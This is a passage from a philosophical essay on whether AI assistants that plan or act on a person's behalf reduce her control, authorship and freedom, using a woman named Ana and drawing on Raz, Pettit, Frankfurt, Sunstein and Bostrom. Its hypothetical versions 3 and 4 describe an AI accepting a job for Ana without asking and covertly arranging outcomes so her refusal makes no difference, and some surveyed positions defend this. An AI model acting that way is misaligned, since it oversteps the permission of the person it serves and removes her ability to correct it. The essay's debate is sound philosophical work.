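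This answer shows that the preference is coherent, but not that it is worth having. Someone who wanted only left-handed helpers could defend her preference in the same way. A reader's comment on *Free to Optimize* suggests the better reply that what matters is how the AI would have acted if you had worked more or less hard. Its inner workings matter only because they determine that. Similarly, if two houses never burn down and only one is insured, the owners' lives may go exactly alike, but only one owner would have been covered in a fire, and people reasonably care about that difference.

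Another reader observed that your future still depends heavily on you. If you pursue wealth, the AI gives you very little and you earn a fortune yourself. If you don't, the AI gives you the fortune and you remain idle. Only your total wealth stays the same. Control is always control over some particular outcome, so a person who cares more about how she spends her days than about her bank balance loses little of the control she values.

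More dependence is not always better, either. When a person's next meal depends on finding work that morning, her choices matter a great deal, and a guaranteed income would improve her life by making them matter less. Preserving dependence can also be expensive, since the flat gift costs 4,000 times as much as the $250. A defender of control therefore has to say which outcomes should depend on us. Yudkowsky suggests leaving the outcomes to people and improving the stable rules under which they pursue them.

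### Determinism and prediction

Even if the laws of physics and the distant past settle everything, a person's future can still depend on her decisions, because those decisions are among the physical events through which the past produces the future. The sceptic in Yudkowsky's essay makes this point by saying, "I am within physics". It is a reply to the old objection that, if everything is already settled, nobody's future was ever open and an AI that fixes an outcome takes nothing away.

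Suppose two houses are heated in winter, one by a stove that burns at a constant rate and the other by a system with a thermostat. Physics governs both completely. Opening a window chills the first house, but in the second the heating works harder and the temperature soon recovers. People in a deterministic world without a meddling AI are like someone in the house with the stove, because what they do still changes what they get. An AI that makes up whatever shortfall it foresees acts like the thermostat.

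Incompatibilists, who hold that determinism rules out free will, consider this kind of dependence too weak for control. They think a person has control only if she could have chosen otherwise with the past exactly as it was. If they are right and the world is deterministic, Ana has no control in any version of her story, so no AI can take it from her. But few people who object to an AI running their lives believe that she had no control before the AI arrived.

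Prediction by itself takes no control away. Suppose a friend writes "Ana will go" on a slip of paper and locks it in a drawer. Ana would still have stayed if she had decided to. On this view, Mitelut and co-authors go too far in claiming that accurate enough prediction pre-empts agency. Acting on a prediction need not reduce control either. Newcomb's predictor acts on its forecast, and a one-boxer would say this makes the choice matter more, because $999,000 depends on it instead of $1,000. Control disappears when someone uses the forecast to cancel the difference the choice would have made.

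People may nonetheless behave differently because they think an AI has predicted them. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem, with a sure dollar in one box and either $3 or nothing in the other. In the larger of two experiments with real money, 15.3% of participants gave up the sure dollar when they believed a random process had filled the second box. When they believed an AI had predicted their choice, although none had, 42% to 45% gave it up. Across both experiments, the mention of an AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39.

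The participants told about an AI estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, even evidential reasoning favours taking both boxes, which brings an expected $2.14, over taking one, which brings $1.86. It favours one box only when accuracy exceeds two-thirds. Someone with the average belief therefore had no good reason on either theory to give up the dollar. Naito and Shirado conclude that the prediction narrowed the futures people considered, but this goes somewhat beyond the data, since the experiments mainly recorded choices and beliefs about accuracy. The effect may not be specific to AI, because a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect in a separate set of imagined scenarios. All the participants could have had the extra dollar by taking both boxes, so they kept their control, though many used it badly.

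### Predictions that close off options

Lawyers have met cruder forms of this problem. In *Prediction, Preemption, Presumption*, Kerr and Earle (2013) distinguish three kinds of prediction. Some help a person see where her actions lead, some guess what she would like, and "preemptive" predictions are used by somebody else to reduce her options. One of their examples is the no-fly list. Before such lists, even a high-risk passenger could usually board unless the authorities had good reason to think she was committing an offence. A predictive list bars her because of what she might do, even if she intends to fly peacefully. Kerr and Earle object that prediction here replaces proof, and they want people to be able to examine and contest others' forecasts about them.

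Ana's AI in version 3 does not fit neatly into this scheme because it predicts what she would like, as a bookshop does when it recommends books, but acts on the prediction before she can, as the keepers of a no-fly list do. It is guided only by her interests, which removes the usual reason for suspicion, but she still cannot contest the prediction before it takes effect.

In *The right to the future tense*, a chapter of her book on companies that profit from personal data, Zuboff describes an ability that such a forecast can displace. Her example is her promise to finish the book, a future that will not exist unless she first imagines it and then wills it into being. By doing this, she writes, people act as "the author of our futures". She thinks this ability now needs protection as a right because companies are building systems to modify behaviour for the sake of "guaranteed outcomes". Hafermalz's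 review, *Zuboff, S. (2019). The age of surveillance capitalism*, also describes the book's target as the use of personal data to determine what people do.

Much of this complaint concerns profit, and Ana's AI isn't selling her to anyone, but the objection to guarantees still applies. If a machine had been set to finish Zuboff's book whenever she faltered, readers would have had a book whether or not she kept her promise. Even if she had written every word herself and never known about the machine, the book's existence would no longer have depended on her will.

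### Frankfurt's intervener

Harry Frankfurt invented a case with the same structure to attack a principle that nearly everyone accepted: a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt (1969), *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones were going to decide on anything else, Black would use a terrible threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to change the decision. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

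Frankfurt accepts that "what action he performs is not up to him", since Jones would have done the same thing anyway. But he thinks Jones deserves exactly the praise or blame he would have deserved if Black had never existed, because Black played no part in what happened. In a footnote, he adds that a machine could take Black's place.

Responsibility is not the same as authorship, but Frankfurt's reason for holding Jones responsible applies to both. Jones's own deliberation produced the action, and nothing else contributed to it. If people author their lives by making their own decisions, Jones authored this part of his, although the result did not depend on him. Someone who values authorship in this sense can therefore be content with a case that a defender of control must reject. John Martin Fischer, in *Responsibility and Control* (1982), likewise takes such examples to show that someone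 can be responsible without having control, though he denies that they prove that responsibility is compatible with determinism.

Critics have attacked the example itself. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* discusses the "flicker of freedom" objection, which holds that Jones had an alternative after all, because Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide, such as a twitch, and Jones might have given a different sign. Frankfurt replies that a twitch is at most a precursor to a decision and is too slight to be a basis for responsibility. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, argues that the case is incoherent, because nothing that a mechanism forces on a person could count as that person's action. David Widerker and Robert Kane raised further objections, and *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) constructs a new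 example to avoid them.

These objections matter less for Ana than for Jones. Black has to be able to control what Jones decides, and the critics doubt that he could do so while Jones still counts as acting. In version 4, the AI leaves Ana's decision alone and changes only what follows from it, so it is clear without a theory of action that where she lives did not depend on her answer.

### The kind master

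Sometimes a person's choices also determine everything that happens to her, but only because someone more powerful allows it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, speaking to Persuasion, describes a Roman example of a slave whose master is so gentle and gullible that the slave can do almost anything he likes. This slave would score high in the table above, since different choices bring different results and the master has no plan to cancel them. The Romans still called him unfree because he acted with his master's permission.

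In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines domination as another agent's power to interfere in a person's choices more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, replacing it or misrepresenting it. An employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions dominates her even if he lets her speak freely. Pettit thinks domination is most serious when it affects the choices that matter most for living well in a given society. His examples include managing one's own affairs, making contracts and moving house. Ana's AI is involved in all three.

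Pettit also holds that people can be dominated without noticing it. Someone who learns years later that another person had such power over her will see that she was less free than she thought. His opponent Niko Kolodny regards inferiority to another natural person as the more basic wrong, and on Pettit's reading of him, this inferiority arises only when people notice the difference in power. On Kolodny's view, Ana would have little to complain about in version 4, because the AI isn't a natural person and she never hears of its plans. On Pettit's view, her ignorance of the plans doesn't rule out domination.

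Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's argument to an AI that is far more intelligent than people and wishes them well. Sparrow concludes that people would still not be free, because they could not resist the AI if it changed its mind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same premises imply that a good and all-powerful God would be unwelcome. Anyone who would welcome such a God must therefore reject one of the premises. This reply will not persuade readers who would also find divine supervision oppressive, but it shows how much Sparrow's argument rules out.

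The difficulty for an ordinary assistant is that domination doesn't distinguish between the versions of Ana's story. If the AI has her passwords and nobody can check what it does with them, it dominates her even in version 1, where it only answers a question. Pettit adds a condition on lasting control. Ana's choices should make a difference now and continue to do so even if the goals of the AI, or of the company behind it, change.

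### What depends on Ana in versions 3 and 4

By the standard of control, version 4 is the worst of the four. The AI's further plans would take effect after Ana's refusal and because of it, so the optimist and the sceptic can agree that her location does not depend on her decision. A few smaller things do, such as whether she joins a new employer or ends up at a foreign branch of her old one. Her month of thinking makes the decision hers in the way that Jones's is his, but a defender of control won't accept that this makes up for the lack of control. Ana only believes that she is steering her life, and Yudkowsky insists that people can want to "really steer" as well.

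The two speakers disagree about Version 3. The optimist takes what the AI has done as given and concludes that Ana has less control than she would have had with an open offer, because staying would now be embarrassing and might cost her some rent. The sceptic holds the AI's policy fixed and concludes that she has lost no control. The AI would have turned the job down if she had been going to stay, so where she lives depends on her as fully as if she had written the letter herself.

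If the sceptic is right, the AI could accept jobs, end leases and perhaps choose friends for Ana over a whole lifetime without reducing her control, as long as its forecasts stayed accurate. Anyone troubled by such a life can side with the optimist and object to how hard each step is to reverse, but an AI that made every step effortless to undo would remove that objection. The remaining complaint, also made against Nozick's result machine, would be about authorship, because Ana got what she would have chosen without choosing it.

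## The case for following a better plan

People routinely follow other people's plans without worrying about it. Walkers take a guide's route, and patients take the dose their doctor set. Defenders of Ana's AI see moving abroad on its advice as a larger case of the same thing. They can argue that a person may defer to better judgement and remain free. They can also argue that people's own decisions are useful only for the results they usually bring, so nobody loses anything when a better method brings better results. A person could accept either argument without the other.

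### Raz's service conception of authority

The argument that deference is compatible with freedom draws on Joseph Raz, even though he also held that people should be part authors of their lives. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate only if it helps the people under it do what they already had reason to do. Raz was thinking mainly of governments and law, but this condition can apply to anyone who gives instructions.

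The central condition is the normal justification thesis, quoted in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011). It holds that the normal way to establish authority over a person is to show that he "is likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" if he treats the authority's instructions as binding than if he tries to follow those reasons directly. The reasons have to be his own. If Ana cares about interesting work and seeing her parents, an AI that sent her abroad because a foreign employer was short of staff would fail the test. Raz's dependence thesis adds that an authority should base its instructions on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them.

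When an authority meets these conditions, its instruction becomes a pre-emptive reason, replacing the reasons on which it was based. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) compares the authority to a judge who hears both parties' arguments and gives a verdict, which the parties then act on without reopening the case. If Ana added the AI's recommendation to the considerations it had already weighed, she would be counting them twice. The instruction replaces only reasons that bear on its subject. An instruction about which job to take excludes reasons about jobs, but has no force on whether she should marry.

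Raz thinks a person who obeys in this way keeps her "ultimate self-reliance", because she uses her own judgement to decide whom to obey, just as she does when deciding to keep a promise or take advice. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds the same idea in Raz's reply to anarchists who believe that autonomy means deciding every issue on its merits. Raz answered that recognising when one would do better to follow someone else can be a wise use of autonomy.

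### Which matters are exempt

Raz's independence condition limits the case for following a better plan. A person should obey an authority only on matters where "it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself". She need not obey even an authority that judges perfectly when deciding for herself matters more than deciding well.

Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about the toys loses nothing by leaving the matter to the board. But if deciding about some rule were an important exercise of a member's autonomy, the condition might fail for her, even if the rule were sensible and the board just as competent.

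The dispute over AI depends largely on how many matters are like the second case. If only a few matters are exempt, perhaps marriage, religion and friendship, an AI could plan the rest of Ana's life without taking anything from her that Raz's theory protects. If careers, homes, children's upbringing and the use of free time are also exempt, the AI could plan only routine matters such as tax returns and train connections. Both sides can therefore fully accept the service conception and still disagree about whether Ana should follow the plan.

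Kirby offers some help in deciding which matters are exempt. On his reading, the condition exists mainly to protect autonomy, and autonomous people partly define what is valuable for them by taking up projects, commitments and relationships. This suggests that a matter is exempt when the decision helps to create the value at stake. Choosing a spouse is a plausible example, unlike choosing a pension fund. Ana's move resembles both, since the AI can compare salaries and rents, but going abroad may also determine what she comes to care about.

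The condition also weighs the benefit of better judgement against the value of deciding for oneself, so the answer may change as AI improves. Ana may not have enough reason to give up a decision to an assistant that judges only slightly better than she does, but she has more reason if it could save her from ten miserable years. Better AI will leave fewer matters exempt unless deciding for oneself also becomes more valuable. A defender of authorship can answer that some decisions belong to a person however large the gap in judgement. Raz doesn't settle this. As Placani points out, he concedes that the two concerns may be incommensurate, in which case it is "undetermined" whether the person is subject to authority.

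### The track-record argument

Outside the exempt matters, a numerical example can show the case for deference. Suppose you and an AI answer many yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 90% of the time, you are right 70% of the time, and your errors are independent of the AI's. The possible combinations are as follows.

| | You are right | You are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 63% | 27% |
| AI is wrong | 7% | 3% |

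You and the AI disagree on 34% of the questions. When you disagree, the AI is right 27 times for every 7 times you are, or about 79% of the time. If you always side with the AI, you will be right on 90% of all the questions. If you split the disagreements evenly, you will be right on 80%. If you side with the AI in 79% of disagreements, to match its success rate, you will be right on about 86%.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumption of independent errors. The AI's lead of 20 percentage points must come from the disagreements, because matching answers are either both right or both wrong. The AI would be right in every disagreement if you were wrong wherever it was wrong, and would still be right in 75% of disagreements if you were right on every question it got wrong.

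When you and the AI agree, the shared answer is right about 95% of the time, so you can be more confident than when you disagree. But knowing whether you agree never changes which answer you should pick. Overruling the AI makes sense only if you can identify questions on which you are right more than 90% of the time.

Suppose you are right 95% of the time on a fifth of the questions, you know which ones they are, and your overall average is still 70%. If you overrule the AI on that fifth and defer on the rest, you score 91%, compared with 90% if you always defer. But if you only imagine that you know better on those questions, and are right 70% of the time on them too, the same policy lowers your score to 86%. With these figures, false confidence lowers your score by four times as much as real insight raises it. People who defer even when they feel sure they know better may therefore be acting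 sensibly.

### Deferring with exceptions

Lange (2025) argues against this conclusion in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He objects to what he calls "AI preemptionism", the view that a reliable AI's answer should replace a user's own reasons for a belief. Philosophers had already objected to the same view about human experts, and Lange thinks their objections are stronger against AI. Because an AI is so often right, users may assume it has accounted for what they know, even when it hasn't. AI systems also shape what people read and see, which makes it harder for them to notice when they are trusting a bad source. And a doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis and stops thinking about the case gives up her own reasons without gaining any new ones. An assistant that explains its answer partly addresses this last objection, as long as the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer.

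Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the AI's answer is a weighty reason to be combined with the user's own. He gives four conditions under which a user should withhold or revisit deference:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

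If none of Lange's conditions holds, the user defers to the AI. This makes the view closer to its rival than their names suggest, because under both she should accept a well-tested system's answer to an ordinary question. The views differ when something looks wrong. Lange's conditions are useful then because they give people specific warning signs to look for, which is safer than overruling the AI whenever they feel confident. The last condition is the riskiest, since people can nearly always think of something the AI might have missed. Lange suggests giving the AI the new information and asking again, which would catch many false alarms.

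Ana could apply these conditions. Her messages may not mention that her father has begun to forget things, or that she has grown tired of her profession. The domain condition is harder to satisfy. Lange wrote that few systems met his standards, and named narrow medical imaging tools as coming close. Researchers can check those tools' readings against later biopsies, but they can't check advice about emigrating in the same way, because each person either emigrates or stays and the two outcomes can't be compared.

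Lange writes about belief, which limits how far either side can apply his argument to decisions. There is little reason to hold a less accurate belief about pension funds just because one reached it alone. But many people see a point in making a slightly worse decision that is their own, which is why Raz needed an independence condition for action. Ana could therefore accept as settled fact the AI's forecast that she would be happier abroad and still think the decision is hers to make.

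### Whether Ana could know that the AI knows better

In the example, the AI is assumed to judge better than Ana, but a real person would have to find that out. Raz requires that people be able to know that an authority meets his conditions, since otherwise their obedience would be haphazard. Placani gives three reasons to doubt that people can know this.

One of Placani's reasons depends on a distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, which means acting as though it were true. If following the AI brings better results, Ana has a practical reason to treat it as an authority, but Placani denies that this is evidence that it is one. This is a difficulty for Raz's theory, but it matters less to Ana, who may be satisfied with better results whether or not their source is an authority. Placani's next reason, which Raz conceded, is that Ana can't know whether the independence condition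 is met if she can't compare the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for herself.

Placani's remaining reason is more damaging. Raz measures authorities by how well they help people conform to "right reason", but never fully explains what that is, and people with different values and traditions will have different ideas of it. The track-record argument needs someone to judge whether the advice was right. Arrival time is enough to judge a route across town, but to judge the advice to emigrate, someone would first have to decide how much a better job is worth compared with Sunday lunches at home, and that may be what Ana is unsure about.

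Placani also reports that another critic, Martin, finds a tension in Raz's account. To check whether an authority still deserves obedience, people have to keep thinking about the reasons its instructions are supposed to exclude. A partial solution is to separate the checking from the obeying. Ana could decide some small matters without help, compare her results with what the AI would have advised, and then follow it without argument on similar matters. This would work for restaurants, travel and household spending, but we can only guess how far success there would carry over to choosing a country.

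*Against Deference to Authority* suggests dropping pre-emptive reasons and relying on justified habits of obedience, which can still help people do better than they would by deliberating. This probably describes most drivers who follow satellite navigation better than Raz's account does. They turn left when told to, without first deciding to exclude their own reasons for going right. But a habit can continue after its source stops being reliable, so people still need to check the source.

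### Whether better results give anyone authority

Stephen Darwall makes a different objection to the service conception in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011). He argues that better compliance with one's reasons is the wrong kind of reason for authority. He agrees with Raz that real authorities create pre-emptive reasons, but thinks they do so because people are accountable to them for obeying.

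McBride sets out Darwall's example of a man saving for retirement. The man would do best simply to follow a financial expert's directives, so the case appears to satisfy the normal justification thesis. Yet the expert plainly seems to have no right to his obedience. If he ignores her, he is foolish with his money, but he hasn't wronged her.

Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority, but replied that his theory doesn't imply she does. Once she names the best fund and the man believes her, she no longer knows better than he does what to do, so the thesis no longer applies. McBride draws two principles from this reply. The first is that an instruction has no authority if it leaves both sides knowing the same thing about the matter. The second is that an authority's subjects must be able to know that the authority knows better. Rules that coordinate people, such as a law about which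 side of the road to drive on, seem to be exempt from the first principle, because they do more than pass on an expert's opinion.

On either philosopher's account, Ana's AI is probably an adviser. This barely weakens the case for following its plan and may even strengthen it, because she can take excellent advice without owing anyone obedience. Darwall's argument is a stronger objection to an AI that acts without asking. The financial expert's skill doesn't entitle her to move a client's savings before the client has spoken to her, even into the best fund available. Similarly, an assistant needs some form of permission to accept a job for Ana, however good its judgement is.

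### Choosing not to choose

Ana could give that permission herself. Sunstein (2014) points out in *Choosing Not to Choose* that people often want others to choose for them, because they have limited time and attention and know that they lack information and may be biased. Many would prefer to leave health and retirement plans to an institution they trust, and some would pay a good deal for the service.

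Sunstein concludes that the line between letting people choose and paternalism is often illusory. An institution that makes someone choose when she wants to delegate overrides her wishes for her own supposed good, which he calls "choice-requiring paternalism". An assistant would be doing this if it refused to plan Ana's move until she had compared twelve cities herself. Anyone who objects to AI planning out of respect for people's choices has to explain why the choice to delegate deserves less respect than others.

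Sunstein argues that whether people should choose or delegate depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from errors. Ana might spend a month of evenings on the job offer and still get it wrong. A capable AI reduces both the burden and the harm, so by this reasoning the case for delegating grows as the technology improves. Defenders of authorship would also count the value of deciding for oneself, but they can't easily use it to justify forbidding delegation. If Ana has thought about what she would give up and prefers her free evenings, forcing her to decide would reduce her authorship of that part of her life.

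Their best answer concerns how many decisions a person hands over. Mill denied that anyone may sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom can't require that a person "should be free not to be free". One choice to hand over everything would remove all the later ones. An assistant is very different from a slaveholder, since Ana can cancel it at any time. Still, a standing permission covers questions she hasn't thought of, some of which will arise when she is older and different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* compares people who fail to govern themselves with political leaders who hold office but have no real power. Someone who spends thirty years approving whatever her assistant proposes could end up in a similar position, especially if she loses the skill to judge its proposals.

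This answer supports limits on delegation, such as permissions that expire or cover one subject at a time. It doesn't show that Ana loses anything by delegating one decision, even a large one.

### Whether authorship is only a means

So far the defenders of the plan have allowed that deciding for oneself may have some value of its own. A bolder defender would deny this and argue that people should decide for themselves only when doing so brings better results, which it doesn't in Ana's case.

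This question has long come up in medicine, because doctors often know better than patients what will help. In *The Value of Autonomy in Medical Ethics* (2006), the philosopher Jukka Varelius rejected bioethicists' arguments that patients' autonomy has value beyond its contribution to their well-being, and concluded that autonomy in medicine has only instrumental value.

The usual arguments for making one's own decisions are vulnerable. People often say that they want to decide for themselves even if they end up somewhat worse off, but wanting something for its own sake doesn't make it valuable for its own sake. A miser wants money for its own sake after a lifetime in which it was useful. Others appeal to respect for persons, which may explain why nobody should impose a plan on Ana, but it doesn't follow that she is worse off if she follows one willingly. Many readers are uneasy about imagined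 cases of contented people whose lives others have arranged, but that may be because they can't set aside their suspicion that such arrangements eventually go wrong, as they often do in real life.

Defenders of authorship can reply that this kind of questioning would undermine almost any value. Friendship also brings benefits, so people who value friends for their own sake could be told that they have confused a means with an end. Every justification eventually reaches something that people simply find worth having. Mill also used the example of money in *Utilitarianism*, but concluded that something people first want as a means can become part of their happiness. If deciding for herself has become part of Ana's happiness, taking that away makes her life worse, however she came to value it.

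Supporters of the plan can accept even that, because a good enough AI would include it in its calculations. If Ana's life goes better when she makes her own large decisions, the best plan will leave those decisions to her. Authorship then becomes one of the things a plan should provide, alongside health and company. But a disagreement remains. On this view, a high enough salary can outweigh authorship, and the AI decides how much authorship Ana needs. When Raz writes about people fashioning their lives through successive decisions, he isn't describing something a planner could hand out in suitable amounts.

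Neither side has a decisive argument. The claim that authorship is only a means explains much of what people say in favour of authorship, and it is simpler than the alternative. But showing that deciding is useful isn't enough to test the claim, since something can be useful and also worth having for itself.

### Plans from family, custom and luck

Defenders of following the plan can also argue from history. Hardly anyone has ever chosen her whole life for herself. Parents pass on a religion, a language and often a trade, custom sets the usual age to marry, and chance affects whom people meet. Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* cites the historian of philosophy J. B. Schneewind, who found that most European moral thought was about whom people must obey and why. The idea of giving oneself one's own law became central only with Kant. Many people who lived before Kant, or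 far from his influence, presumably had good lives.

If Ana had stayed in her town, it might have been because her parents did and because a teacher once said she was good with numbers. None of these influences came from studying her interests, and some arose without anyone thinking of her at all. It would be odd if a plan became less hers because it was based on a better understanding of her.

Raz's own theory lends some support to this. In *The Morality of Freedom* he tied the ideal of personal autonomy to industrial societies, where technologies change quickly and workers move from job to job, so people have to keep making choices to get by. The ideal may therefore suit other conditions less well. People in a society where AI handles most of the adapting might need it as little as medieval villagers did.

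One answer is that custom never guided people as thoroughly as an AI could. A village might tell a young woman to marry and roughly when, and her family might offer three suitors, but nobody told her how to settle a quarrel or spend a free afternoon. Custom was the same for everyone, so each person had to work out how it applied to her. Families, teachers and priests also disagreed, and somebody had to choose between them. An assistant can fit its plan to one person, fill in the details and revise it every week. People could then stop making the decisions that custom left to them, even if nobody ordered them to follow the plan.

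Mill would add that custom's long history doesn't justify it, since he thought custom had stunted people. A defender of authorship can argue that AI stunts people too, and accept that most lives in history lacked something. This position is consistent, but the defender must then concede that a life can be good with little authorship in it, which makes authorship one good among several rather than a condition of all the others.

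### Purpose when nobody needs to try

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which technology has matured, society is well governed, and machines can do everything better than people can. He calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy, because people could still fill their days with exercise, study, shopping and bringing up children. Under deep redundancy, much of that would lose its practical point too. People would have less reason to go to the gym if a pill brought the same fitness, or to spend a Saturday looking for a sofa if a machine could predict which one they would like best.

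Ana's situation is a small piece of that world. The AI has made her deliberation unnecessary, at least for finding out where she would be happiest. So for this one decision, Bostrom's question about what would be left for people to live for applies to her too.

His answer is fairly hopeful. People could still have intense pleasure, rich experiences, and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as players of games do. A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole with a club, so a machine that drops it in doesn't achieve her purpose. Other purposes would come from relationships and traditions. If Ana's mother wants a letter that Ana has written herself, no assistant can supply it, nor can one stand in for someone who wants to honour her ancestors in person.

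If Bostrom is right, a person can live well even if nothing important depends on her efforts. In that case, the fear that a life without necessary choices would be empty is not a reason to resist the AI's plan. Ana could follow the plan to another country and put her energy into friends, music and a garden that is hard to grow.

His examples also help defenders of authorship. Some goals include a condition about who achieves them, and an AI can't meet that condition for someone else. If Ana wants to live a life she has worked out for herself, her goal is like the golfer's, and the better plan fails by her own standards, however pleasant the life it leads to. But this defence works only for people who have such a goal. It makes authorship look like a serious hobby, which people should be free to pursue or leave alone. Anyone who agrees with Mill that people are worse off for not choosing their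 plan of life, whether or not they mind, will find this defence far too weak. They still need to give those who disagree an argument that doesn't depend on what Ana happens to want.

### What the position allows in versions 2 and 3

Version 2 is easy for defenders of better plans to justify. Ana reads the plan, sees that it serves aims she already has, and agrees to it. She is following her own judgement, so she keeps the self-reliance that Raz describes. The AI raised the question of leaving without being asked, but so does a friend who sends her a job advertisement, and few people would say that the friend had taken something from her. It is harder to establish whether she has good enough grounds for trusting the plan. She can meet Lange's last condition by telling the AI about her father, and she can ask someone who knows the foreign city.

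The two arguments for following a better plan apply differently to version 3. Ana hasn't deferred to the AI, because it acts before she has an instruction to follow or a view about whether to trust it. Kirby argues that Raz can claim that authority preserves self-reliance only if an authority's legitimacy depends on its subjects reliably believing that it meets Raz's conditions. By that standard, Ana's self-reliance played no part in the decision. She also didn't choose not to choose, unless she had earlier told the AI to accept any job it was sure she would want. If she had, Sunstein's argument would cover version 3 almost as well as version 2.

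Someone who values authorship only as a means to good results has no objection in principle to the AI accepting the job without asking Ana. It predicted correctly, so she has the job she would have taken and was spared a month of worry. Even so, this person should usually want the AI to ask first. Suppose it is 99% sure she would accept, undoing a wrong acceptance would take her 1,000 hours, and asking her would take one. She would then lose ten hours on average if the AI acted without asking and one hour if it asked, provided she answers correctly and the offer stays open. With these figures, the AI has to be more than 99.9% sure before acting without asking saves her time. Above that level, only someone who values authorship for its own sake would still want it to ask.

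## Whether choosing from a menu written by an AI is free choice

In version 2, Ana can reject the AI's plan, and people on all sides want her to have that power. They disagree about whether this makes her acceptance a free choice, since the AI chose the plan she would be accepting. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines Jill, a new graduate who becomes a teacher. Her society may have barred women from civil engineering, the career she preferred. A village chief may have pressed her to want what he wanted, or an official may have picked the job for her. Foster thinks such facts may change how we judge the result even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway.

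In version 3, Ana's AI acts like the official. A plan or a shortlist raises the other two worries, because whoever writes it decides which options she sees and how they look to her.

Suppose Ana is moving abroad and needs somewhere to live. An AI narrows the 1,000 flats she could rent to three. The flat she would have chosen from the full list is among them, and she chooses it. Economists measure freedom of choice in several ways, and they disagree about whether she has lost any.

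### Counting the options

Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), proposed three rules for judging which of two option sets offers more freedom:

- Any option on its own offers as much freedom as any other on its own, since neither gives the person a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, does not change how they compare.

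Each rule sounds harmless, but anyone who accepts all three has to measure freedom by counting options. Flat A alone ties with flat B alone, so adding C to each means that A and C tie with B and C. C alone also ties with D alone, so adding B to each means that B and C tie with B and D. A and C therefore tie with B and D, and the same reasoning shows that any two pairs of flats tie. A pair beats a single flat, so adding another flat to each side makes three flats beat two, and so on up to 1,000.

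By this measure, the AI has taken almost all of Ana's freedom, but three damp basements would give her as much freedom as the three flats she received. Foster traces the problem to the rule about single options, which ignores how good they are. He also weakens the other two rules. A new option no longer has to increase freedom, and adding the same option to two sets must preserve their ranking, but removing it need not. The possible measures are then counting, counting up to some limit, and treating all sets as equal. If the limit were three, the AI's cut would not have reduced Ana's freedom. Foster thinks counting makes sense when we know only the number of options, but we usually know something about what people prefer.

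Standard economics goes to the other extreme and values a set of options by its best one. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) explains that, on this view, a consumer who lost every option except the one she was going to choose would be just as well off. Ana's three flats would then be as good as the 1,000, and the AI could have sent her only one.

Foster also considers combining the two measures, for example by averaging the number of options in a set with the number of all available options that the set's best member beats or ties with. If Ana can rank all the flats without ties, the full list scores 1,000 and her shortlist scores 501.5. Three flats of which the best ranks 900th would score only 52, so this average does distinguish a good shortlist from a bad one. But a list containing only her favourite would score 500.5, just one point less than the shortlist of three, even though it leaves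 her no choice.

### Tastes that may change

Unchosen options can also be useful to someone who might change her mind. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers a person who chooses a set of options now and picks from it later. This person thinks a set is at least as good as any part of it, and she may prefer two sets combined to either one separately. Kreps showed that she behaves as if uncertain about her future tastes.

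Suppose Ana will sign a lease in two months. She now wants a short commute. When she signs, there is a 60% chance she will still want that most, a 30% chance she will care most about quiet, and a 10% chance she will most want space for her parents to stay. Whichever she wants, some flat on the full list will be worth 10 points to her. Her present favourite, near the office, is worth 10 points if she wants a short commute, 4 if she wants quiet and 2 if she wants space. No other flat near the office is worth more in any of the three cases.

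| Flats Ana can choose from | Number of flats | Value of the best one for her present taste | Average value across her possible tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full list | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Three near the office | 3 | 10 | 7.4 |
| One suited to each taste | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Her present favourite alone | 1 | 10 | 7.4 |

Both shortlists include the flat she would choose today, but only the varied one leaves her a good alternative if she changes her mind. Three well-chosen flats can give her as much flexibility as all 1,000, while adding two flats near the office gives her no more than her favourite alone.

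This reason for keeping options open depends entirely on uncertainty. As Foster observes, if we could predict someone's choice with certainty, her other options would have no value on the traditional view. A better forecaster could therefore send Ana a shorter list without reducing her flexibility. Ruth Chang and Shannon Vallor would object that choosing is partly how people settle what they care about. Ana's taste after reading three listings may differ from the taste she would have after a Saturday walking around the city, and she can't tell from the AI's forecast which taste she should prefer.

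### Fasting and starving

For Sen, an option can have value even to someone who would never choose it. A person who fasts may eat as little as a person who starves, but she counts as fasting only because she could eat. If the food disappeared, she would lose something even though she never intended to eat it. Sen therefore suggests describing a choice together with its alternatives, so that choosing a flat from 1,000 is a different act from choosing the same flat from three.

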